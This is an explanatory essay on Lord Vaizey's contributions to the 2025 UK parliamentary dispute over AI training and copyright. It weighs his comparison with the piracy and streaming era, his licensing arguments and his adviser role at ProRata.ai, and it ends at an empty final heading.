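# Lord Vaizey on AI, copyright and the creative industries

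## The UK dispute over AI training and Vaizey's part in it

Ed Vaizey, Lord Vaizey of Didcot, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and a former minister for culture and the digital economy. In May and June 2025 he spoke three times in a parliamentary dispute over whether companies that build artificial intelligence may use books, songs, photographs and journalism without asking or paying the copyright owners. Copyright gives its owner, called the rights holder, control over who may copy a work. The rights holder is sometimes the novelist or songwriter who created the work, but is often a publisher, record label or picture library to which the creator has transferred the right.

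### Why training involves copying

In training, an AI model learns patterns from a large collection of text, images, music or other data. The developer of a language model gives it the start of a sentence, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the model's numbers (its "weights") according to how good the prediction was. Repeating this over billions of examples produces a model that can write. Image generators learn similarly, by predicting the visual noise the developer added to a picture, until they can produce a picture from noise alone.

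The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces where copies arise in AI training. A developer, or more often a third party, first assembles a dataset of examples, usually by crawling the web. Common Crawl hosts the pages it has scraped, while the LAION datasets hold links to images stored elsewhere, along with text describing them. The developer then downloads the works to its own machines. During pre-processing, it removes duplicates and poor material, splits text into words or fragments of words, converts these into numbers, and may compress images down to their main features. Further copies can be made at this stage and during training. Under UK law, a copy can take any form or medium, provided that it retains the creative expression of the original.

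A developer could have needed permission for the copies it made while building a model even if the finished model contains no copies. Google told the government that its models are not databases but networks of "learned relationships". Models do not normally store individual works as separate files, but they sometimes memorise them, particularly when the same work appears many times in the training data. A court in Munich held that song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model were evidence that it had memorised them, and the Publishers Association, a UK trade body, pointed to a model that reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word.

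### What UK law allows without permission

UK lawyers and officials discuss AI training under the heading of text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which usually involves copying it. A TDM exception lets someone copy works for this purpose without the rights holder's permission. The UK has a narrow one, in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the analysis is for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The copy must also carry a sufficient acknowledgement, unless that is impossible for practical or other reasons.

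A researcher who passes the copy to anyone else, or uses it for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. But a contract cannot take the exception away, so any term in a journal subscription that forbids copying permitted by section 29A is unenforceable.

A company that trains a model to sell access to it gets little help from this, because its purpose is commercial. It also cannot have a university make the copies for it, because the university may not hand them over. The wording covers copies of works, though, and does not directly address a model that a university has trained on them.

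Some developers also rely on section 28A of the same Act, an exception for temporary copies. The UK government considers that both exceptions apply only when a developer meets their conditions. So someone who copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, meaning the rights holder's permission on agreed terms, usually for payment.

Other countries are more permissive. The European Union has one TDM exception for scientific research and another for any purpose, though rights holders can opt their works out of the second. Singapore's exception covers both commercial and non-commercial use. In the United States, developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts assess case by case. By March 2026, more than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun there.

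### Where developers and rights holders disagree

The disagreement is about how to read the 1988 Act and where it applies. The UK government's consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that some developers believed the existing exceptions already covered training in the UK. Developers that train abroad may argue that UK law does not apply to them. Rights holders reject both arguments and maintain that copying their works for training infringes their copyright in the UK.

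The developers have the stronger position on where training takes place. Copyright is territorial, so the law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying happens. Large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, outside the UK, usually in the United States. In the first UK judgment on the subject, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the court left rights holders one possible way round this by accepting that a model trained abroad could in principle count as an infringing copy in the UK. But it held that the model would have to contain or reproduce a copy of a work, and it found no evidence that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, did so. The case was under appeal when the government reported in March 2026.

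A rights holder therefore has a strong claim against copying in the UK, where the largest developers do little of it, and a much weaker claim against a model trained abroad. Small British firms are more exposed to the stronger claim. Many of them fine-tune an existing foundation model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They often do this in the UK, where its copyright law applies to them directly, and they lack the resources to move the work abroad.

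AI firms say that uncertainty over lawful access to data creates legal risk and holds back innovation in the UK. Many rights holders answer that the law already permits licensing and needs no change. They say they lack the means to enforce it, because developers disclose little about their sources and creators often cannot find out whether a particular work was in a dataset. It is also unclear how far copyright determines where companies train their models. The UK government lists computing resources, energy costs and the wider regulatory environment among the other factors, and concedes that its evidence on the effect of copyright is "limited and uncertain".

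### The consultation's four options

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out these options:

- Option 0: leave copyright law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that training on copyright works requires a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad TDM exception, open to commercial users, with few or no restrictions.
- Option 3: create a TDM exception with an opt-out for rights holders, and require more transparency from developers.

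The government initially preferred option 3 but has since dropped it. This option would have let developers train on anything they could lawfully access, including material on the open web, unless the rights holder had reserved their rights in a machine-readable form. Developers would have needed a licence to train on material reserved in this way.

Option 3 would have reversed the default under the 1988 Act, by which rights holders keep control of commercial copying without having to do anything. They would have had to opt out to keep control over the use of their work in training. Much would have depended on how easily they could do so, and the UK government admitted there was a problem. The most widely adopted tool, a file called robots.txt that tells web crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, applies to whole sites rather than individual works. Publishers can use it to block particular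 crawlers, and more than half of news publishers were already blocking the main generative AI crawlers with it. But it offers no general way to allow one use of a work, such as search indexing, while refusing another, such as generative AI. Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures and a workable way of reserving rights.

Ministers decided against leaving the law alone because that would have prolonged the uncertainty for everyone. They decided against a broad exception because it would have left rights holders unable to control the use of their works or seek payment for it. Option 1 would have given rights holders the clearest route to payment and stopped firms that provide services in the UK from avoiding the rule by training elsewhere. But ministers thought it likely to make the country significantly less competitive, feared that some of the most capable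 models would not be available to British users, and doubted that it would produce more licensing.

### The Data Bill and ping-pong

While the consultation was open, the same argument broke out over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, or Data Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity checks, customer data and records of underground pipes and cables. Its long title, given in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), mentions neither copyright nor AI, but peers (members of the House of Lords) added clauses on both before the bill left their House. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*, a law firm's summary, describes the clauses as covering compliance with UK copyright law and transparency about web crawlers and training data. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party), led the campaign for them, and the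 House of Commons, the elected chamber, removed them.

The dates below come from the table of debates published with the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, except for those of the consultation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | The government introduces the bill in the Lords |
| 19 November 2024 | Lords second reading, the debate on general principles |
| 3 to 18 December 2024 | Lords Grand Committee, four sittings |
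| 17 December 2024 | The consultation opens |
| 21 and 28 January 2025 | Lords report stage |
| 5 February 2025 | Lords third reading |
| 6 and 12 February 2025 | Commons introduction and second reading |
| 25 February 2025 | The consultation closes |
| 4 and 11 March 2025 | Commons committee stage |
| 7 May 2025 | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 12 May to 11 June 2025 | Ping-pong, nine sittings |
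| 19 June 2025 | Royal Assent: the bill becomes an Act |

Ping-pong is the stage at which a bill passes between the Commons and the Lords until both agree on its text. When one House receives a change from the other, it can accept the change, amend it, reject it with a reason, or propose an alternative. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* explains that if one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, known as double insistence, the whole bill is lost. Peers who want to keep an argument going therefore have good reason to send back a revised clause instead of the old one, and Kidron and her supporters did so several times.

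Long exchanges between the two Houses are rare, because the Lords usually asks the Commons to think again and then gives way. The Data Bill came back to the Lords five times, on 12 and 19 May and on 2, 4 and 11 June. By the third debate, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue", according to the opening speech in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The exchange ended on 11 June, when another crossbencher, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, withdrew his changes and the Lords accepted the government's amendments, as Decision Marketing's *Four years in the making, UK data reforms are passed* reported. The Act required ministers to publish a report and an economic impact assessment on copyright and AI within nine months, and they did so on 18 March 2026, just inside the deadline.

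### Vaizey's offices and his record on the bill

Vaizey had a long history in both policy areas before these debates. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, he was MP for Wantage, in Oxfordshire, from May 2005 to November 2019, and spoke for the Conservatives on culture in opposition from 2006. He entered government in May 2010 as a Parliamentary Under-Secretary, the most junior rank of minister, at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. Until that December he also held a joint post at the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, covering culture, communications and the creative industries. He became Minister of State for Culture and the Digital Economy, across the same two departments, on 15 July 2014, though brief accounts of his career tend to describe him as minister for the digital economy for his full six years in government. He left office in July 2016.

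Vaizey joined the Lords in September 2020 and sat on its Communications and Digital Committee from October 2020 to January 2023, well before the consultation and the Data Bill. In January 2026 he told the Lords that he was co-chair of the All-Party Group on Creators, according to Parallel Parliament's *70 Lord Vaizey of Didcot debates*. He has also declared an interest as an adviser to ProRata.ai, a company that seeks to pay creators when AI models use their work.

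Vaizey spoke little on the Data Bill. Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Vaizey of Didcot contributions*, an index built on Hansard, the official report of debates, lists speeches on 12 May, 19 May and 2 June 2025, the first three of the five Lords sittings during ping-pong. It lists nothing from him at second reading, in committee, at report stage or at third reading, and nothing on 4 or 11 June. Westminster Brief's *Lord Vaizey of Didcot*, also drawn from Hansard, gives the same three dates, but its entries for him begin only on 12 May 2025, so it cannot show whether he spoke earlier. Even his longest speech, on 12 May, runs to under a thousand words. In it he drew on his dealings with technology companies as a minister.

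Vaizey argues that AI developers can and should license the creative work they train on, and that Parliament should make them disclose what they use. He wants disclosure overseen by a regulator such as Ofcom, which already regulates broadcasting and online safety. He supported Kidron's amendments, but told the Lords on 2 June that the creative industries would not collapse if the amendment before them failed, and that British AI would not grind to a halt if it passed.

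## The comparison with illegal file-sharing

Vaizey thinks AI developers could end up paying for creative work, partly because he saw a similar dispute end in payment. In his speech of 12 May 2025 he said that in 2010 technology companies were "busily ripping off" the intellectual property of the creative industries. When he asked Google what it would do about searches that led to illegal copies, he recalled, the answer was "absolutely nothing". A new law targeted teenagers who downloaded music, which he considered pointless. Courts then began ordering blocks on pirate websites, and subscription services such as Spotify, Netflix and Amazon Prime offered reasonably priced legal alternatives. People had predicted the death of music, film and television, but he told peers that these industries had "never been healthier". He concluded that a commercial solution is possible "when people work together".

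In *Copyright isn't dead in the age of AI*, an article for the newspaper City AM, Vaizey described "a strong sense of deja vu". He wrote that ministers in the 2010s heard that copyright was outdated and that infringement was "the price of modernity", and that licensing then produced those same three services. This history is broadly right, but he gave the wrong legal basis for website blocking, and the recovery came later and was less complete than he suggested.

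Some pressure to loosen copyright in those years also came from his own government, which was adding exceptions after a review by Professor Ian Hargreaves. In a February 2014 debate (Hansard, *Westminster Hall*, 2014), John Whittingdale, the Conservative chair of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, complained of a lack of hard evidence for the economic benefits Hargreaves had forecast. Vaizey defended the exceptions and said the government had drawn one of them, which let people copy music they had bought, "as narrowly as possible".

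### Google and search results

Users and pirate sites made the pirated copies, and Google's search engine helped people find them. In 2025 Vaizey complained that the company would not act on this, but as a minister he had been much milder in public. In a January 2011 debate on Google's dominance of search, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said the company had gained its market share "by giving consumers what they want" and that the internet had done very well without over-regulation. He was already holding round tables on piracy by then.

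By that December, Vaizey was praising Google. In a Commons debate, he said its relations with rights holders had improved significantly over the previous 18 months (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Google could now remove an infringing page from its results within four hours, which he called "very impressive", but it had not agreed to rank legal sites above illegal ones. He acknowledged that this caused rights holders "extreme frustration" and hoped for a voluntary solution.

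Removing pages one at a time had limited effect. Whittingdale told MPs in 2014 that the music industry had sent Google more than 50 million notices, each covering a single page, and that pages went back up as soon as they came down. He wanted Google to take a whole site off the front page of results after 10,000 notices. He also cited a count in which 252 of 400 top-ten results (63%) led to illegal sites, apparently for searches that added "download" or "MP3" to an artist's name. Google's figures, for searches on the artist's name alone, showed mostly legal results.

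Whittingdale's committee had already said that it "strongly condemns" Google's failure to deal with pirate sites in its search results (UK Parliament, *Supporting the creative economy report published*, 2013). Vaizey replied in the 2014 debate that the government wanted Google to do more and would keep pressing it. That May, Geoff Taylor, chief executive of the record industry body BPI, said advertisers and payment companies had taken voluntary action while Google had paid "lip service" (Advanced Television, *Downing Street*, 2014). In a written answer in March 2015, Vaizey told MPs that round tables with search engines "have been productive" and that work continued (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

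So Google took some action, but four years of voluntary talks had not settled the ranking of search results. That experience supports the legal duty Vaizey now favours more than it supports his belief that the two sides can solve the problem by working together.

### The Digital Economy Act 2010

The law aimed at downloaders was the Digital Economy Act 2010, which the Labour government hurried through Parliament in the last days before a general election. Under the Act, rights holders would report suspected file-sharers to their internet providers. The providers would send warning letters and keep an anonymous list of repeat offenders, and rights holders could then ask a court for the names in order to sue. Later, providers might have had to slow or suspend repeat offenders' connections.

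Vaizey told the Lords that the Act "effectively criminalised, to coin a phrase, the teenager in their bedroom". This was loose, because the scheme relied on letters, civil claims and restrictions on internet access, not prosecution. In December 2011 he had told MPs that the letters would be "of an educative nature" and would not cut anyone off.

The letters never went out. According to a government notice, *Ofcom to review aspects of Digital Economy Act*, the internet providers BT and TalkTalk challenged the scheme in court, arguing among other things that it was disproportionate and broke European rules on data protection and online commerce. The codes needed to run the scheme never became law, and by 2014 it had effectively been abandoned.

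Its failure supports Vaizey's view that the Act was "completely unworkable". He said he had known this when he became a minister, but he did not say so in debates at the time. In January 2011 he told MPs he was "seeking to implement" the Act, and in December he expected the necessary codes the following year. In February 2014 he said the government had "not resiled from it", though he admitted "significant technical obstacles" and welcomed an industry plan for voluntary warning letters. He may have had doubts that he kept private, since ministers are expected to defend their government's policy.

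It is less clear that acting against individual users was pointless. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research on threatened lawsuits, tougher laws and warning notices. Most of the studies found that these measures reduced piracy or increased legal sales, although one found no effect on cinema takings. But the measures were expensive and unpopular, which is a better reason for abandoning them than the one Vaizey gave.

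### How website blocking worked

Vaizey said the music industry "found a solution by using the Fraud Act", which allowed courts to order that websites be blocked. But film studios used copyright law, not the Fraud Act, to win the first such order against an internet provider. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) describes how they used section 97A of the 1988 Act to make BT block its customers' access to Newzbin2, a site that indexed pirated material. Vaizey himself named section 97A in the Commons in December 2011 and said he was delighted that existing law had been enough.

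He may have been thinking of a different kind of case, in which a site's operator was prosecuted. *Sentencing Remarks of His Honour Judge John Evans* (Evans, 2012) concerns Anton Vickerman, who ran a site from his home in Gateshead that gave the public access to films, television and music. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, which Tech Monitor noted was a common-law offence, and Evans sentenced him to four years in prison. The conviction was not the basis for blocking a site.

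The 2010 Act also contained powers to block sites. The government gave them up in August 2011 after the regulator Ofcom concluded that they "would not be effective", in the words of an official statement quoted by TorrentFreak (2011). Courts instead ordered blocks under the older copyright law, covering more than 125 sites by April 2015.

Danaher and colleagues tested whether the blocks changed people's behaviour. Because the orders covered almost every UK internet user, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each block.

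Blocking a single site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. Its users went to other pirate sites or got round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. When courts ordered blocks on 19 video sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, affected users used paid legal streaming 7% to 12% more. The researchers found evidence that it had become too much trouble to find and learn to use yet another pirate site.

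These results concern film and television, not music, but they support Vaizey's account. They indicate that blocking helped by moving people towards paid services. They also show that enforcement had this effect only once it was broad and legal services were available.

### What streaming repaired

The *Executive summary* (2022) of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's music streaming study reports that recorded music revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell from £1.9 billion in 2001 to £0.8 billion in 2015. By 2021 it had recovered to £1.1 billion. The regulator called streaming "pivotal" to the recovery from piracy, which strongly supports Vaizey's main point.

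But the recovery was slow. Spotify was already operating in 2011, when Vaizey named it in the Commons among dozens of legal music services, but revenue did not reach its low point until 2015. If licensing for AI took as long to pay off, many creators would wait years for the benefit.

The claim that recorded music has "never been healthier" is also wrong. BPI's *New generation of British artists helped UK recorded music market in 2025* (2026) reported revenue of £1.57 billion for 2025, including £1.07 billion from streaming. This was a record in cash terms and the eleventh annual rise in a row, but Complete Music Update pointed out that the industry was still well short of its 2006 level after inflation. Subscription growth has also slowed. UK consumers spent 3.2% more on subscriptions in 2025, which Music Business Worldwide noted was no more than inflation.

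Vaizey's claim is better supported for entertainment as a whole. *Streamed and retail entertainment sales grew four times faster than UK economy* (2026), from ERA, the trade association for digital and retail entertainment, put UK sales of music, video and games at a record £13.3 billion in 2025. But not all of these industries had been in danger. In December 2011 Vaizey told MPs that British film was having one of its best years in two decades.

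### Who received the money

Streaming did much less for many musicians than for the industry as a whole. Kerry McCarthy, a Labour MP, told Vaizey in 2011 that artists received too little from services like Spotify to live on. He agreed, but replied that "even some money is better than none".

The competition regulator's figures support her point. An artist could earn around £12,000 a year from 12 million streams, or about a tenth of a penny per stream, and fewer than 1% of artists reached that many streams. In 2021 a Commons committee concluded that streaming "needs a complete reset", as MediaWrites reported.

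The best defence of streaming comes from the regulator, which found no evidence that the major record labels were making substantial and sustained excess profits. It attributed low earnings mainly to the number of artists releasing music, which doubled to 400,000 between 2014 and 2020, and to listeners' preference for a small number of them. Songwriters' and publishers' share of streaming revenue had also risen, from 8% in 2008 to 15% in 2021. On this view, the licensing system was working but had to divide a limited sum among many people.

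Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer and Musicians' Union member, was less forgiving in the debate of 12 May 2025. He supported transparency for AI developers but said the issue was "not just about rights holders", and asked how a music executive could be paid more than all the country's songwriters put together. His objection matters for AI because licence fees go to whoever owns the copyright, so a deal between a developer and a record label could repeat the history Vaizey describes and still leave the musicians with very little.

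### From pirated songs to trained models

Replying to the same debate for the government, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch accepted part of the comparison, agreeing that AI should not become a way to "whitewash copyright piracy". Vaizey's case is in one respect stronger now than in 2010, because Google linked to copies that other people had made, whereas AI developers copy works themselves or use datasets that others have copied for them.

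The harm from AI training is different, though. A pirated song can take the place of a sale of that song, and Danaher and colleagues report that most research finds piracy significantly reduced sales of music and film. A model trained on a song does not usually replace it, unless the model has memorised the song and can reproduce it. The model learns from millions of works and may then compete with musicians in general, including those whose work it never used. This makes it much harder to show what any one songwriter has lost, or to set a fair price for any one song.

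In his article, Vaizey describes copyright as a "market mechanism" that turns creative work into something its owner can sell or license. If so, the owner is entitled to be asked for permission even when the use has not lost them a sale. This is a good argument for requiring permission, but it does not show how much that permission is worth.

Rights holders also have less bargaining power over AI developers than they had over Spotify. A streaming service needs the catalogues that its customers expect, and the catalogues of three companies account for more than 70% of UK streams. The competition regulator found that this put music rights holders in a strong position. A developer training a general-purpose model can leave out most individual works, and many whole catalogues, without its customers noticing.

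Streaming also won over people who had been pirating music, because it was more convenient than pirate sites. An AI developer that already has copies of the works gains less from paying for a licence. A licence may bring better data or remove a legal risk, but removing the risk is worth paying for only if the risk is real. Enforcement would therefore have to play a larger part than it did for music.

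It would also be harder, because training takes place out of sight and, for the largest models, mostly abroad. Rights holders could find a pirated song by searching for its title, and a British court could order British internet providers to block a foreign website. Existing copyright law was enough to block Newzbin2, as opponents of new legislation could fairly point out, but the film studios knew which site to take to court. A novelist usually has no way of knowing which developers have copied her book.

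## Permission and payment for training

Whether a developer has to pay for creative work depends first on whether it needs permission to copy the work. Suppose an illustrator sells prints from her website, and fans, bloggers and image-sharing sites have reposted her drawings, often without her name, on dozens of pages she does not control. A developer in the UK then uses a crawler to collect pictures for a commercial image generator.

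### The illustrator's position under each rule

Under a TDM exception with no opt-out, the developer may copy her drawings from any page it can lawfully access. She cannot refuse or charge for a licence, because the developer does not need one. She could put her own site behind a paywall, but the developer could still use the reposted copies.

An exception with an opt-out lets an artist refuse to have her work used for training, provided she does so in a form that a crawler can read. She can do that easily on her own site, but if a blog copies her drawing, the crawler reads the blog's robots.txt file, which the blogger controls. She would have to find every copy and persuade each site to block the crawler or take the drawing down. A reservation stored in the image file would carry over to more copies, but not to a screenshot. Baroness Jones told peers on 12 May 2025, in the debate that Westminster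 Brief reproduces, that much online material lacks clear metadata, the attached information that could identify a work. She was arguing against Kidron's disclosure amendment, but the problem is at least as serious for an opt-out. An opt-out also comes too late for models that developers have already trained.

The reposted copies may themselves infringe her copyright, so it is uncertain whether a developer has lawful access to them. The UK government reported in March 2026 that Singapore's exception covers infringing copies if the user did not know they were infringing.

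If the law requires a licence in all cases, the developer needs the illustrator's permission wherever it found the drawing. This gives her the strongest legal position. But the developer may not know who drew an unsigned picture on a blog, and negotiating over one drawing would cost both sides more than the drawing is worth as training data. A careful developer would probably license a large picture library and leave her out.

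The illustrator could also be paid without being asked for permission. An Indian government working paper of December 2025 proposed a compulsory blanket licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed but would have to pay. A government agency would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would distribute it to rights holders. The illustrator might receive something, but she could not refuse to let developers use her work. Vaizey argues for commercial licensing, which lets owners refuse permission or be paid for granting it.

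### The 2022 exception and Vaizey's committee

In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, proposed the first of these rules, an exception for all commercial purposes with no opt-out. Vaizey was then on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was starting an inquiry into the future of the creative industries.

*A creative future* (2022), from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, includes the transcript of the inquiry's main session on AI and copyright, held on 11 October 2022. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, called the proposal "a bit of a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He said it would give any business in the world free use of his members' data, whether it was a large American technology company or a tiny start-up in the north of England. He estimated that licences for text and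 data mining were already worth £335 million a year to publishers. Paul Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, warned that even an opt-out would be "highly complex, particularly for an individual", although a large company might manage it.

Vaizey was present but put no questions to these witnesses. When he opened the first session of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry in September, he had asked witnesses about the sector's economic value and how to explain it to politicians. On 18 October he arrived late and asked about venture capital. Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat, raised the exception with ministers on 22 November. Julia Lopez, then a minister at the culture department, told the committee that her department was "not convinced of the value" of the work and that she was "fairly confident" it would not go ahead.

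The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, *At risk*, on 17 January 2023. The committee's notice that day, *Don’t let complacency jeopardise the creative industries*, described the proposals as "misguided" and called for an immediate pause. The committee argued that international businesses could take other people's content and profit from it without paying the creators. Vaizey was still a member at the time; the House replaced him and three colleagues on 31 January (Hansard, 2023). He therefore shares responsibility for the report's conclusion, but his questions in these sessions were about other subjects.

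When the Lords debated the report in July 2023, Lord Vaizey joked that he had been "kicked off the committee" and said that the government had "climbed down, thankfully" on its plans to weaken intellectual property (Hansard, *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2023). He said people wanted certainty and did not want ministers "messing about with an IP regime that, broadly speaking, works". He spent only a few sentences on this in a long speech that gave more time to museums, tax credits and music education.

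Vaizey has not opposed every copyright exception. As a minister in 2014, he defended in the Commons a set of copyright reforms that introduced a narrow exception for non-commercial research. In 2023, he welcomed the end of a plan to extend that exception to commercial users without requiring them to pay.

### What he said about the opt-out

The consultation that closed in February 2025 had proposed a different rule, an exception with an opt-out. Vaizey said very little about it. In his speech of 12 May he told peers that the opt-out model was interesting "because it implies that you can have a conversation between big tech and creatives", who could then opt out or opt in, and he went straight on to licensing deals.

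Many of his allies rejected the opt-out outright, but Vaizey did not do so in this remark. He may have meant that an opt-out is tolerable if it leads to negotiation, or that anyone who proposes one has already admitted that the two sides can negotiate, so developers might as well ask for a licence. The second reading fits better with the rest of the speech and with his City AM article, where he wanted ministers to stand "firmly behind the application of UK law". He did not say in either the speech or the article whether he would accept an opt-out that worked.

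The conversation he described would be of little use to the illustrator. If a newspaper blocks a crawler, the developer's lawyers may make it an offer, because it has a large archive and publishes more every day. But a developer that finds one illustrator's drawings reserved can move on to the next site.

### The patent argument

On 12 May, Vaizey said it was "utter hypocrisy" to claim that the national interest required taking the creative industries' intellectual property. He argued that no technology chief would say "I think it is fine if people take our patents" on the grounds that this was how to get economic growth, and that they would instead go to court and ask for their money.

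Elon Musk, who founded xAI, one of the companies Vaizey named in the speech, is at least a partial exception. In 2014 he announced that his car company, Tesla, would not sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. But Musk chose to give up Tesla's rights, and Vaizey objects that creators would not get to choose.

A more serious difficulty is that patents and copyright protect different things. A patent covers how an invention works and stops other people from using it, even if they came up with it independently. Copyright covers the way a work expresses something and leaves its facts, ideas and methods free to use. To get a patent, the inventor has to publish a description of the invention, and competitors may learn from it as long as they do not make or use the invention. UK patent law also allows experiments on a patented invention. A developer could argue that training resembles reading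 the patent, because the model learns how drawings are composed, which copyright does not protect, and seldom reproduces any particular drawing.

This reply is more convincing about the finished model than about its training. The developer has to copy the whole drawing to learn from it, and copyright restricts copying, whereas a person can study a published patent without infringing it.

Giorgio Fazio, an economist at Newcastle University, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2022 that creative firms depend less on patents than other industries do and more on copyright, trademarks and design rights, some of which are weaker. He said they also struggle to borrow because they have little that a lender will accept as collateral. This helps Vaizey's case, since weakening copyright would affect businesses that have few other assets.

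The patent argument cannot settle whether Parliament should create an exception. Vaizey assumes the copying is wrong when he calls it "ripping off". If Parliament made it lawful, he would need to show that the new rule was unfair or harmful. The charge of hypocrisy shows only that technology companies would dislike a similar rule for themselves.

In the same speech he conceded that "there may be AI start-ups that need open source", saying that he totally accepted this and that his target was big tech. This makes the boundary harder to draw. He did not explain what he meant by open source. If he meant open-source models, which other firms can inspect and adapt, a start-up that uses one still depends on whatever copying the original developer did. If he meant freely available training material, he was conceding that some small firms might have a case for using work without a licence. He did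 not propose an exemption for them, and Conway's complaint about the 2022 plan suggests that the size of the user matters to rights holders too.

### The case for an exception

Two academics argued to Vaizey's committee in 2022 for loosening copyright law. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property lawyer at the University of Sussex, called the EU's opt-out "a good compromise" and said the UK should at least match it, or companies might move to France or Amsterdam. Nicola Searle of Goldsmiths, University of London, said she would like to side with the creative industries but found it hard to see how individuals could license their work to AI developers "in any practical way". She thought trying to make them do so would be bad for British AI.

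Searle drew on some of the same history as Vaizey. Google Books, Napster and the early YouTube all used huge amounts of copyright material, generally without paying and sometimes with doubtful legality, and good licensing schemes for services such as YouTube came later. She doubted that different licensing rules early on would have changed the technology much. Vaizey concludes from the streaming years that payment is possible, but Searle's account is a warning that it may come only after the technology companies have built their businesses.

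Her practical point is the strongest objection to licensing in all cases, and the illustrator's unsigned drawings show why. It is weaker for large catalogues, where one contract can cover millions of works. The argument about companies leaving the country is less certain. Guadamuz himself said the UK was already a leader in AI without any change in the law, citing Stability AI, a British start-up valued at $1 billion.

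When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, so the High Court did not decide whether training in the UK infringes copyright. The court ruled on 4 November 2025 that the finished model was not an infringing copy. A company with its headquarters in London could therefore train its model elsewhere and avoid the question of whether training infringes. This supports the view that strict rules alone will not bring British creators much money from the largest models. It also suggests that a country can be home to a successful AI company without hosting its training, which weakens the claim that British AI depends on a copyright exception.

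### Licensing deals and the record industry's study

When people say licensing is impractical, Vaizey answers that it already happens. On 12 May he cited the Financial Times, which had noted at the start of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had a licensing deal with the company. The deal is good evidence that a major newspaper can license its work, but little evidence that an illustrator can.

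Vaizey made a broader case in the City AM article, which presents *Driving UK Growth*, a study published by the consultancy WPI Economics and the BPI. He named four new services that the study profiles (Human Native, Klay Vision, Voice Swap and Sound Patrol) and described them as fully licensed by some of the world's largest owners of music rights. He also cited a survey of independent record companies in which nearly 80% regarded licensing music for AI as key to future growth, but fewer than 20% were actively doing it.

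Vaizey took the gap between the two figures as a sign of "enormous growth potential". Roughly 60% or more of the companies surveyed want this business and do not yet have it. They may be waiting for clearer law, as he believes, but AI developers may also not be offering enough, or may not want small catalogues at all. A survey of sellers cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not cover what buyers would pay. Vaizey did not say how many companies replied or how the researchers chose them, so it is hard to know how far the percentages apply to the industry. The BPI also represents the companies that would collect the fees, which gives it good reason to present the market as promising.

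Even so, the growth of licensing affects the legal argument. International copyright treaties allow countries to create exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if the exception does not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Conway suggested in 2022 that a broad exception might break these rules. The more often rights holders sell licences for training, the easier it is to argue that such sales are a normal way of exploiting a work. American courts likewise consider the effect on a work's potential market when deciding whether a use is fair.

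### ProRata.ai

Vaizey advises ProRata.ai, a company that stands to gain if paying for content becomes normal. He declared this role in his speech of 12 May. The role is a reason to check his claims about licensing against other evidence, though it does not make them wrong.

ProRata runs Gist.ai, a search engine that answers questions from licensed material. It opened in December 2024 and later had 500 publishers by the company's own count, according to Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata’s generative AI licensing model*. In its terms for publishers, ProRata (2025) promises content owners half the revenue when Gist uses their material in an answer. Josh Freeman, a ProRata executive, told Ellis (2025) in *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution* that the company divides this half according to how much of the answer rests on each source's claims.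 If a set of answers earned £100 and one publisher supplied a fifth of the material, it would receive £10.

To share revenue with publishers, ProRata has to work out where an answer came from. It told Press Gazette that sharing revenue is harder in generative AI than at Spotify or YouTube "because you can't count", and that it had built a system to do the counting. ProRata says the system identifies which sources shaped a response and to what degree. Publishers have to trust its measurements, much as musicians rely on a streaming service to count plays. When several newspapers report the same fact, someone also has to decide which of them gets the credit.

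ProRata pays for the use of works in AI search, not in training. Its search engine looks up documents when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them, so the company can link a payment to a source. Training spreads the influence of millions of works across a model's weights, and there is usually no way to tell which illustrator's drawings produced a particular line. A publisher could earn money from Gist every day and still receive nothing for the copies that developers made when they trained the underlying language models. The partners are mainly publishers, so whether a journalist or illustrator receives any of the money depends on their contract. ProRata shows that revenue sharing can work for AI search, but it does not resolve the dispute over training.

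### The government's retreat in March 2026

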